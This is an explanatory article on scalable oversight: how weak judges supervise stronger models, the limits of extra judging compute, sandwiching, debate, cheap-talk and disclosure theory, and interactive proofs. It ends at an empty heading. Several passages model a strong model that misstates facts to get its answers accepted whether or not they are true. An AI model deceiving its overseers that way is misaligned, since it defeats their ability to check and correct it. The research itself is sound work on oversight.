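# Knowledge asymmetry between weak overseers and strong models as a limit on scalable oversight

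## What it means to oversee a model that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI models more capable than their supervisors. An overseer (or judge), either a person or another model, supervises mostly by reading an answer and deciding whether it is right or good enough. Developers use these verdicts to test the model, train it, or decide whether to act on its output. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask for supervision that stays reliable after models pass broadly human-level performance, including where the models have important knowledge that people lack.

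An overseer does not have to be able to produce an answer to judge it. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid, and much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on checking being easier than solving. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) takes its model of the problem from the theory of computation, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier" that the result of a hard computation is correct. That verifier lacks computing power, but an overseer can also lack facts, and then it is much less obvious that checking is easier than answering, or that more effort helps.

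### Knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the verdict of an ordinary AI judge as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing being evaluated and $C$ is the context that comes with it. The judge adds only its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights. A verdict can therefore be wrong because a needed fact is missing from $x$, $C$ and the weights, or because the judge mishandles facts it has. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise traces judgment errors to limited knowledge or limited reasoning, and separates both from bias, a systematic preference for something irrelevant to the task.

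A knowledge-bound error is a wrong verdict that an overseer reaches because it lacks a fact it needs. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and the strong model answers 12 May, but the true date is 21 May. The overseer has never come across the chemist and nothing about the answer looks odd, so the overseer accepts it. Rereading the answer or asking itself the same question fifty times would give it no better grounds for a verdict. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) calls facts like this "arbitrary", meaning that no general pattern lets anyone infer them.

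A reasoning-bound error is a wrong verdict by an overseer who has the needed facts but does not work through them correctly. Suppose the strong model states that 37 crates of 48 kg each weigh 1,676 kg, and the overseer accepts the figure at a glance. The statement contains everything needed to catch the mistake. Forty times 37 is 1,480, eight times 37 is 296, and the total is 1,776, so the model dropped a carry. An overseer who redoes the sum will probably find this. People do get such checks wrong, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses one error rate for the human failing to carry out a check properly and another for the check itself passing a false claim.

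In many real cases, an overseer needs both knowledge and reasoning to catch an error. You et al. give drug dosage as an example of a claim that a judge may be unable to settle from memory. A model might recommend 300 mg of a drug four times a day for a 16 kg child when the prescribing information caps the daily dose at 60 mg per kg. The cap for this child is 960 mg a day, and the recommendation totals 1,200 mg. An overseer that doesn't know the cap will miss the overdose, however good its arithmetic. An overseer that knows the cap but compares it with a single dose instead of the day's total has made a reasoning-bound error.

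An overseer who once read the cap might be unable to state it when asked, but remember it after thinking for a while about related drugs. For that overseer, the fact is inaccessible rather than absent. A model stores an inaccessible fact but does not recall it when asked for it directly, whereas it does not store an absent fact at all. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes most of the factual errors of the strongest models it covers to inaccessible facts, some of which the models recovered by thinking. More thinking can therefore fix some errors that look knowledge-bound.

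How much an overseer appears to know also depends on how the question is asked. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they instead supplied a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. An overseer may thus recognise a fact it could not have supplied, so counting every failure of recall as a missing fact would overstate how many errors are knowledge-bound.

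### Test-time compute and the generator–verifier gap

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers or judges, with its weights unchanged. A judge can use more of it by reasoning longer before its verdict, or by giving many verdicts and combining them. Combining verdicts averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that when models ranked their own solutions repeatedly, the rankings became steadier while their systematic errors levelled off.

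Researchers use "generator–verifier gap" (or "generation–verification gap") for two different quantities. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times. One attempt per question gets 60 right on average, and 90 questions get at least one right answer across the ten attempts. A verifier then picks one answer per question and is right on 70.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as a shortfall, here 90 − 70 = 20 points: the model produced a right answer and the verifier failed to pick it out. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as a gain. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$,

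$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f),$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ stands for the same answers reweighted by the verifier's scores. In the example this is roughly 70 − 60 = 10 points. The two quantities move in opposite directions. A perfect verifier would bring the shortfall down to zero and the gain up to 30, so a large gap is bad news in one usage and good news in the other.

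Here, "generator–verifier gap" means how much the strong model can get right that its overseer can't recognise as right. "Verification advantage" means how much better a single model is at checking answers than at producing them.

The verification advantage varies a great deal by task, which is one reason to take missing knowledge seriously. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models filter their own answers. On trivia questions, the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was right about 41% of the time, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right about 9% of the time, and filtering added 17 points, though the smaller models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a trivia question depends on whether the fact appeared in the model's training data, so checking the answer adds little.

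The basketball result is in tension with this, but the experiments differ. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate scores, while Song and colleagues made each model check what it had just produced, and a model probably has the most trouble rejecting its own wrong answers. Song and colleagues also paired different models. With the verifier held fixed, the gain shrank as the generator became more capable. A smaller model checking a larger one, which is the pairing that matters for oversight, did not reliably produce any gain.

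### The argument against relying on more judging compute

The case that a weak overseer cannot think its way up to the level of a strong model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most overseer errors are knowledge-bound.
2. Thinking longer adds no facts.
3. So more computation at judging time cannot close the generator–verifier gap.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds likely depends on the task. For instance, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that a more capable verifier detected errors better on open trivia questions but not on multiple-choice exam questions. Bias also complicates the count, because an overseer who favours long answers makes mistakes that fall under neither heading.

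Premise 2 is partly a matter of definition. If a fact is absent from the judge's weights and context, and the judge has no search tool and nobody to ask, it cannot get the fact by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues formalize this by treating extra computation as post-processing of a fixed model. The same holds for the missing observations that You and colleagues describe in the oversight of AI agents, such as whether a file on a computer changed. For inaccessible facts, the premise is empirical and could well be false for some of them.

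Thinking can also make up for a missing fact, in a loose sense. An overseer who does not know when the chemist was born, but knows when she took her doctorate, can reject a birth year that would have made her nine at the time. The overseer already knew enough to reach the right verdict, so missing the contradiction would have been a reasoning-bound error. This makes the two types of error hard to count from the outside, because nobody can list everything an overseer might have used.

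Suppose an overseer gets 30 verdicts in 100 wrong, 20 of them because it lacks a fact. Perfect reasoning would correct the other 10, but those 20 would stay wrong except for lucky guesses. If only 10 of the errors came from missing facts, perfect reasoning would correct 20. A gap remains in both cases, so the word "most" in premise 1 mainly affects the size of the gap, which is what matters to anyone deciding where to spend effort. The argument also applies only to computation. Premise 2 does not apply to an overseer who can consult documents or learn from the strong model, although facts learned that way come from the model whose honesty and accuracy are in question.

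### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that the overseer cannot answer but someone else can. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a coding model, and people who cannot code then try to match its performance using a training process of their own. In another, people who are fluent in English or French but barely know the other language try to do the same for a translation model.

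Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol. Non-experts work with the model and may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The model has most of the skill or knowledge the task needs but does not apply it reliably. At the end, experts supply the reference verdict, which the researchers use to find mistakes that the non-experts had no way to see.

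In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed answer labels and limited the non-experts to chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. On MMLU, a set of high-school to professional exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant's best score by itself was 66%. On QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words, participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough to read the story. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, while the assistant scored 67% by itself. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

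These numbers are encouraging, but they come from only eight participants, after the researchers dropped two who did far better unaided than the rest. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a truly superior model would. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that some of the improvement came from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. A person and a model can outscore either one alone this way, without the person ever judging an answer that they could not have given. A good sandwiching score is therefore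 weak evidence of oversight unless it beats the score that this kind of deference would produce.

Results also depend on how the experimenters make the overseer weaker. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges. In some tasks, the strong models could read an article that the judge could not. In others, everyone saw the same material and the judge was a weaker model. In the first kind, the experimenters make missing information the judge's main handicap by hiding the article, so these tasks can be used to test a remedy for missing facts but not to measure how often overseers lack facts in ordinary use. The sandwich design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want software but lack the expertise to specify it fully.

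### Consultancy, debate and elicitation

In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, though Kenton and colleagues also ran an "open" version in which the consultant chooses its side.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong models argue before a weaker judge, usually for opposing answers. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that a judge who could not find the right answer alone can still pick it.

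Elicitation means getting a model to reveal what it knows, by prompting it, training it or reading its internal states. Cotra's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It had learned from a vast amount of text about illness, but when asked for health advice, it tended to write like a random internet user.

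## The information-theoretic argument that thinking longer cannot supply missing facts

In a paper first posted in September 2025 and later revised, Zhao and colleagues prove a version of premise 2, that thinking longer adds no facts, for models that answer questions from memory. Their theorem limits how much information a model's final answer can contain about the truth, and the limit is the same however long the model thinks.

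### Mutual information

The limit is a quantity called mutual information. Suppose a question has 1,024 candidate answers, all equally likely. Ten yes/no questions that each halve the number of candidates would identify the right one, because $2^{10} = 1024$, so the uncertainty about the answer (its entropy) is 10 bits. A clue that rules out three quarters of the candidates leaves 256, or 8 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits of information.

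The mutual information between the truth $A$ and some other quantity $B$ is the average amount by which learning $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy before learning $B$ and $H(A \mid B)$ is the average entropy afterwards. If $B$ has nothing to do with $A$, the mutual information is zero.

This figure is an average, so it can describe quite different situations. A model that averages 2 bits of information per question might narrow every 10-bit answer down to 256 candidates. Or it might know one answer in five and nothing about the rest, since a fifth of 10 bits is also 2 bits.

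### The chain from truth to answer

Zhao and colleagues take their model of facts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A fact is "arbitrary" if the right answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is independent of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays come close, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help you work out a particular person's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts. None was in autumn, when the birthday falls.

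Test-time compute is modeled as an algorithm that queries a trained model. Each query can depend on the model's earlier responses, and after $k$ rounds the algorithm produces a final answer from the transcript. This covers long chains of reasoning, majority votes over many samples, and scoring every candidate by the probability the model assigns to it. The algorithm may not change the weights or consult anything outside the model.

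Under these rules, the truth can reach the final answer by only one route:

$$A \to \hat{p} \to T_k \to \hat{R}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the trained model, $T_k$ the transcript and $\hat{R}$ the final answer. The truth influences the weights through the training data. After training, each query depends only on the question and the transcript so far, and each response depends only on the query and the weights. Anyone who already had the weights would therefore learn nothing more about the truth from the transcript.

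A general result called the data-processing inequality covers any chain of this kind. Processing can lose information about the starting point, but it can't add any. For a question $c$, this gives the theorem:

$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;T_k \mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p} \mid c).$$

The number of rounds, $k$, does not appear on the right-hand side. Fifty rounds of thinking have the same ceiling as one.

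To define the mutual information between a chemist's birthday and a trained model's weights, the theorem treats both as random, although neither actually varies. It averages over the ways the facts could have turned out and over the models that training would then have produced. The ceiling therefore describes a class of questions, and nobody can determine it for a single question just by examining a model.

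The theorem also holds for facts that are not arbitrary, because the data-processing inequality applies to any facts. Assuming that facts are arbitrary gives a reason for the ceiling to be low. If answers are independent and the training data never mentioned the one in question, then $I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$ is exactly zero.

### From missing information to wrong answers

Fano's inequality converts the ceiling into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty remains once someone has seen the guess. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding the right answer among $m$ candidates takes at most a further $\log_2 m$ bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 bit plus the error rate times $\log_2 m$. For equally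 likely candidates, rearranging gives

$$\Pr[\hat{R} \ne A \mid c] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p} \mid c) + 1}{\log_2 m},$$

with information in bits.

With 1,024 candidates and no stored information, the error rate is at least $1 - 1/10$, or 90%. With 2 bits of stored information, it is at least $1 - 3/10$, or 70%. The actual error rates are higher than these lower bounds. Blind guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, and a model that had stored one answer in five would be wrong about 80% of the time.

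The bound weakens quickly when some answers are much more likely than others, because the initial uncertainty is lower and this reduces the numerator. If one of the 1,024 candidates is right 90% of the time and the others share the rest, the entropy is only about 1.5 bits, and the lower bound on the error rate of a model with no stored information is less than 5%. Always naming the favourite would be wrong only 10% of the time, so a question like this hardly tests knowledge.

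The bound caps how many questions a model can answer correctly. It does not directly limit false answers, because it also counts "I don't know" as an error. In the 2-bit example, the model can be right on at most 30% of questions, so if it attempts 80%, it must answer at least 50% of all questions falsely. Extra thinking can therefore do harm if it mainly makes a model more willing to answer, which is what Zhao and colleagues saw in several of the models they tested.

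### From answering to judging

Zhao and colleagues apply their theorem only to answering. A verdict, though, is also an output that a model computes from what it has. Let $C$ be whether the strong model's answer is correct, $V$ the judge's verdict, and $Z$ everything the judge has to go on, meaning the question, the answer, any accompanying material and the judge's own weights. If the judge can consult nothing else, then $C \to Z \to V$ is a chain like the one above, and

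$$I(C;V) \le I(C;Z).$$

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this for verifiers in general and shows that no series of verifiers working from the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on that evidence. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives a simple practical case in which a vision model that sees only a cropped screenshot cannot certify an improvement outside the crop.

The version of Fano's inequality above is useless here. With two options, $\log_2 m = 1$, and the minimum error rate comes out at zero or below. Scarlett and Cevher point this out and give a sharper form for the binary case. If half of the strong model's answers are correct, the judge's error rate $P_e$ satisfies

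$$h(P_e) \ge 1 - I(C;Z),$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. With 0.1 bits of information about correctness, $h(P_e)$ is at least 0.9, so the judge gets at least about 32% of its verdicts wrong.

| Judge's information about correctness (bits) | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
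| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 0% |

In the top row, the verdict cannot depend on whether the answer is correct. A judge that accepts 70% of the right answers must also accept 70% of the wrong ones. Aksu writes the effect of a check in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}]} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{right}]}{\Pr[\text{wrong}]},$$

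where $\beta$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones. When the two are equal, the odds stay as they were. If 80% of the strong model's answers are right, then 80% of the accepted ones are right too, whatever the judge's acceptance rate.

Such a judge can do no better than follow the base rate, accepting every answer if most are right and rejecting every answer if most are wrong. If 80% of answers are right, accepting them all gives 80% accuracy but catches no errors, so a judge that knows nothing relevant can still look accurate. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from learning theory. They show how to turn a language model into a classifier of true and false statements, and on an even mix of the two, its error rate can be close to 50% for facts with no learnable pattern.

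Repeating the check helps only if the repetitions add something new. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a strong model is right 55% of the time. By Aksu's formula, an answer that passes one check is right 83% of the time, and one that passes five independent checks is right 99.9% of the time. But five verdicts from one judge on the same evidence are not independent. As the number of votes grows, the majority becomes wrong on exactly those questions where a single verdict is more likely wrong than right. This can easily happen when the judge lacks a fact, for instance if the false answer sounds more plausible than the true one.

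Having copies of the judge discuss the case does not supply missing facts either. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to such discussions and finds that each round can preserve or lose information about the original evidence, but can't increase it unless an agent goes back to the evidence.

A weak judge can also pass its ignorance on to the model it trains. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as a process in which people form an internal judgement of what they want and then express it as a label. Cao uses Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error for any learner trained on the labels. Information missing from the internal judgement is also missing from the labels, so collecting more labels does not supply it.

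Judging an answer, however, takes less information than producing one. An answerer needs all 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 candidates, but a verdict carries at most 1 bit, so partial knowledge is much more useful to a judge than to an answerer. Suppose a judge knows only that a person was born in autumn. If it had to name the birthday, it would be wrong about 99% of the time. Now suppose a strong model proposes dates, half of them right and the wrong ones spread evenly across the year, and the judge only has to accept or reject each one. If it accepts only autumn dates, it will accept every right date and reject three quarters of the wrong ones, so only 12.5% of its verdicts will be wrong.

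A judge's error rate depends on the kind of mistakes the strong model makes as well as on what the judge knows. If the model says the chemist was born on 12 May when the true date is 21 May, knowing that the birth was in spring doesn't help the judge. A judge with partial knowledge can catch large errors but not small ones, and a capable model probably makes more small ones.

### Facts that are stored, inferable or derivable

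The ceiling $I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$ counts everything in the weights, including facts that the model cannot normally recall. By this measure, a diary encrypted with a short key contains full information about its contents, because someone with unlimited time could try every key. The theorem therefore does little to limit how many inaccessible facts thinking can recover. A judge may perform far below its ceiling, and thinking can move it closer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning recovers stored facts that are otherwise effectively out of reach, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that it recovers 40–65% of them in models built for reasoning.

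*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that a model learning from its own output cannot create information it lacks. But if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, it can still use its own checks to improve its answers.

Storage limits suggest that missing facts are still a real problem, at least for small overseers. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold roughly 29 billion bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the model has room for almost any particular fact, but not for all of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. A judge a hundredth of that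 size must lack many facts that a much larger model could store.

A judge who lacks a fact may still have information about it, because real facts are correlated. Suppose the judge in the chemist example knows when the chemist took her doctorate but not when she was born. If people in her position usually took theirs between the ages of 24 and 35, the judge can narrow a century of candidate birth years to a dozen, a gain of about 3 bits. The judge may need to think to get those bits. The theorem allows this, since the information was in the weights all along. So a fact's absence from the training data shows that the ceiling is zero only if the fact is arbitrary.

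The bound does not limit what a model can work out in mathematics. A number determines its prime factors, for example, so the entropy $H(A \mid c)$ is zero, and so is every other quantity in the theorem. A model can have no information about the answer in this sense and still be right every time, provided it does the computation.

This happens because Shannon's information theory, which includes mutual information, assumes that observers can compute without limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the theory therefore cannot easily explain how mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, or how the game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that accounts for the observer's computational limits.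 Computation can create this kind of information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it.

By a measure like that, a judge who works through a long proof gains information, which is a good reason not to read Zhao and colleagues' theorem as a general limit on thinking. But in the birthday example, if the date is independent of everything the judge has, no amount of computation will let the judge do better than guessing.

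### Compute-limited and information-limited cases

Zhao and colleagues distinguish compute-limited cases, where the model has enough information about the answer but fails to extract or use it, from information-limited cases, where the information is weak or missing. More thinking can help in compute-limited cases but is not enough in information-limited ones.

Many questions require both background knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as $A = f(c, K)$, where $K$ is the background knowledge and $f$ is the reasoning that turns it into an answer. In the drug example from earlier, $K$ is the daily cap of 60 mg per kg and $f$ is the arithmetic. Thinking longer can help a judge recall the cap or redo the arithmetic, but it can't supply a cap that the judge never stored.

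Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions that require hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning on the same questions left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points. Access to search therefore determined whether compute or missing information limited the model's performance.

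*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) suggests that the relative value of extra computation and extra information also depends on how capable the model is. It measured the two effects separately in six models, using AI agents that had got stuck on a task. Extra computation raised the weakest model's probability of success by 0.13 but did not raise the strongest model's. In cases where all six models usually failed, extra information still raised the probability of success by between 0.12 and 0.25.

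That seems to support the argument against relying on more judging compute, but the support is less clear for overseers. The overseer is assumed to be the weaker model, and for the weakest model in the study, computation accounted for slightly more of the total benefit than information did. The agents were also doing tasks rather than judging someone else's answers. The result suggests that missing information will matter more as overseers improve, but that extra computation could still help weak ones.

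### Information from outside the judge

Search changes the result because it breaks the chain. If the model can query an outside source $O$, the transcript depends on both the weights and the source, and the theorem becomes

$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;(\hat{p}, O) \mid c).$$

The new ceiling is higher whenever the source contains something relevant that the weights do not. More test-time compute can then help even with arbitrary facts, because the model can use it to find and read evidence. Tools can also supply new information. *Interaction Scaling* argues for running a program against its tests because this shows how the program behaves, whereas rereading the code gives only the model's prediction.

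A message from another model may or may not raise the ceiling. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) considers a message $M = g(C)$ that one agent computes from a context $C$ (here the material given to the agents, not the correctness of an answer). The message gives a receiver who already has $C$ no new information about the right answer. A second copy of the judge that reads the same material can send only messages of this kind.

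A strong model can supply what longer thinking cannot, because its message may depend on facts that the judge has never stored. If the message gives the prescribing information's dose cap as 60 mg per kg, the judge has the number it was missing and can do the arithmetic. But the number comes from the model under examination, and whether the judge has reason to believe it is a separate problem.

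## Formal results on when an informed party can convince a less informed judge

When a strong model supplies a fact that the judge lacks, the judge benefits only if the model has a reason to tell the truth or the judge can check the claim. Economists have studied what an interested party will reveal, mostly in dealings between buyers and sellers, and computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test a powerful party's claims.

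### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who must choose an action after hearing the sender's message. The message doesn't directly affect either party's payoff and the receiver can't check it, a situation economists call cheap talk. How much information gets through depends on how far the two parties' interests differ.

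Suppose a model can determine what share of the claims in a long document are right, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The judge tries to estimate the share exactly, but the model does best when the estimate is 0.1 too high. Exact figures aren't credible, because the model would inflate them if the judge believed them. But the model can credibly report whether the share is below or above 0.3, which leads the judge to estimate 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. When the true share is 0.3, the best estimate for the model is 0.4, halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by misreporting a share on either side of 0.3. If the model did best with an estimate 0.25 or more too high, no message would be credible.

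A model that is trying to get its answer accepted, whether or not the answer is right, is an extreme case. If the message "I checked this carefully" led the judge to accept 90% of the time and any other message led to 60%, the model would always send that message. So every message the model actually uses must lead to the same chance of acceptance, and the verdict can't depend on whether the answer is right. Some messages might support the answer a little more strongly than others, but never by enough to change what the judge should do. The judge does just as well by ignoring the model and following the base rate.

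The data-processing bound allows a strong model's message to carry facts that the judge lacks, but cheap-talk theory shows that the judge may be unable to use them. The cheap-talk result assumes that the model's objective is to have its claims accepted whether or not they are true. A model whose objective is mostly to be right is closer to a sender that exaggerates only slightly, and it can convey quite a lot of information.

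### Statements the sender can prove

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can keep quiet about a product's quality but can't lie about it, for instance because every statement comes with a certificate.

Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 2.5. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 would then do better by showing their certificates. Once they did, buyers would take silence to mean quality 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so sellers of quality 2 would show theirs as well. Only sellers of quality 1 would stay silent, so buyers could infer the quality of every product.

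This works only if buyers know that the seller has a certificate, that showing it costs nothing, and that they will be able to read it. A judge without the relevant knowledge may not meet these conditions. If a model gives a chemist's birthday without any evidence, the judge should be suspicious if birth records for such people are easy to find, but not if none survive. A judge who has never heard of the chemist probably doesn't know which is true.

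Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a receiver who is not suspicious enough, or does not know what to ask, can still reach the right decision if several informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests. Whoever loses from the receiver's current opinion has a reason to produce the fact that corrects it. AI debate relies on the same idea. But these models still assume that the parties can't lie, so the judge has to be able to recognise a proof.

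### A claim that is easy to check

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a result that was very hard to find but very easy to verify. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, points close together always have different outputs. The conjecture was that, under this condition, no two points anywhere share an output. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but gives the same output for different points.

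Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the check "an extremely quick verification". The determinant of the map is −2 everywhere, yet three different points have the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The third output, for example, is

$$2z_1 - 3z_1^2 z_2 - z_1^3 z_3.$$

This output is 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4), and at (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other outputs take a few more lines to check. Finding the map was harder. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant all have to be zero, and Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find a map that works. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

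A judge given the map can do this calculation without knowing anything about the conjecture's history. Without the map, the judge can only rely on memory. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. The question contained a claim that contradicted what Claude had learned, but nothing Claude could check by calculation.

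If the strong model says that a chemist was born on 21 May, it can't support this with a calculation. It can only offer another statement, such as "the parish register gives that date", which the judge also has to check. Negative claims can be even harder to check. No single document could confirm that nobody has ever reported a certain drug interaction, although a single case report would refute it.

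### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a weak judge questions a powerful, untrusted prover. The judge must very probably accept a true claim if the prover is honest, and very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does.

Random checks make this possible. Suppose a model claims that $C$ is the product of two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product ordinarily takes a billion multiplications. In a test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, the judge instead picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about three million multiplications. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. A wrong table passes 20 such tests less than once in a million. The tests are independent because the judge draws a new random list each time, unlike repeated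 verdicts from a judge who lacks a fact.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends this idea to people, who sometimes make mistakes in carrying out a check. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes it properly. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pass, multiplies it by

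$$\frac{1}{1 - c(1-q)}.$$

The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches $1/\delta$. This threshold keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim at or below $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers.

For Freivalds' test, $q$ is 1/2. If the person gets 95% of checks right and wants $\delta$ to be 5%, five passes are enough. A true claim is then accepted at least 77% of the time, assuming the model always responds adequately.

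The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and only one fails, a random check misses it 95% of the time. With the same targets as before, the organiser would need 62 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would fall to about 4%. Checking all 20 requirements would be much better. Small random checks are most useful when each check has a good chance of exposing an error, wherever the error is.

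The formula also covers a judge who lacks the facts. If a false claim is certain to pass, then $q = 1$ and each pass leaves the score unchanged. Asking the model to explain itself also leaves the score unchanged, unless the judge can check something in the explanation. The protocol allows such questions because they help the judge decide what to check next, but it does not count the replies as evidence.

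The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge with modest computing power can use an interactive proof to verify any computation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long. But the judge has to know exactly what the computation is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box. In the paper, the black box mainly represents human judgement, but it also covers facts that nobody can derive, such as search results and sensor readings.

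*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes three ways to make efficient checking possible again. The judge can have an honest opponent question the prover, as in debate. The computation can be one whose result stays the same even if the black box gives a few wrong answers. Or the source of the facts can sign its answers cryptographically, so that anyone can confirm where an answer came from without consulting the source again.

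Signing a statement is a formal counterpart of citing a source. If a medicines regulator signed the statement that the daily cap is 60 mg per kg, an untrusted model could pass it on and the judge would know that it came from the regulator and that nobody had altered it. The judge would then have to trust the regulator instead of the model, and the regulator could still have signed a wrong statement.

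### Debate on a small game tree

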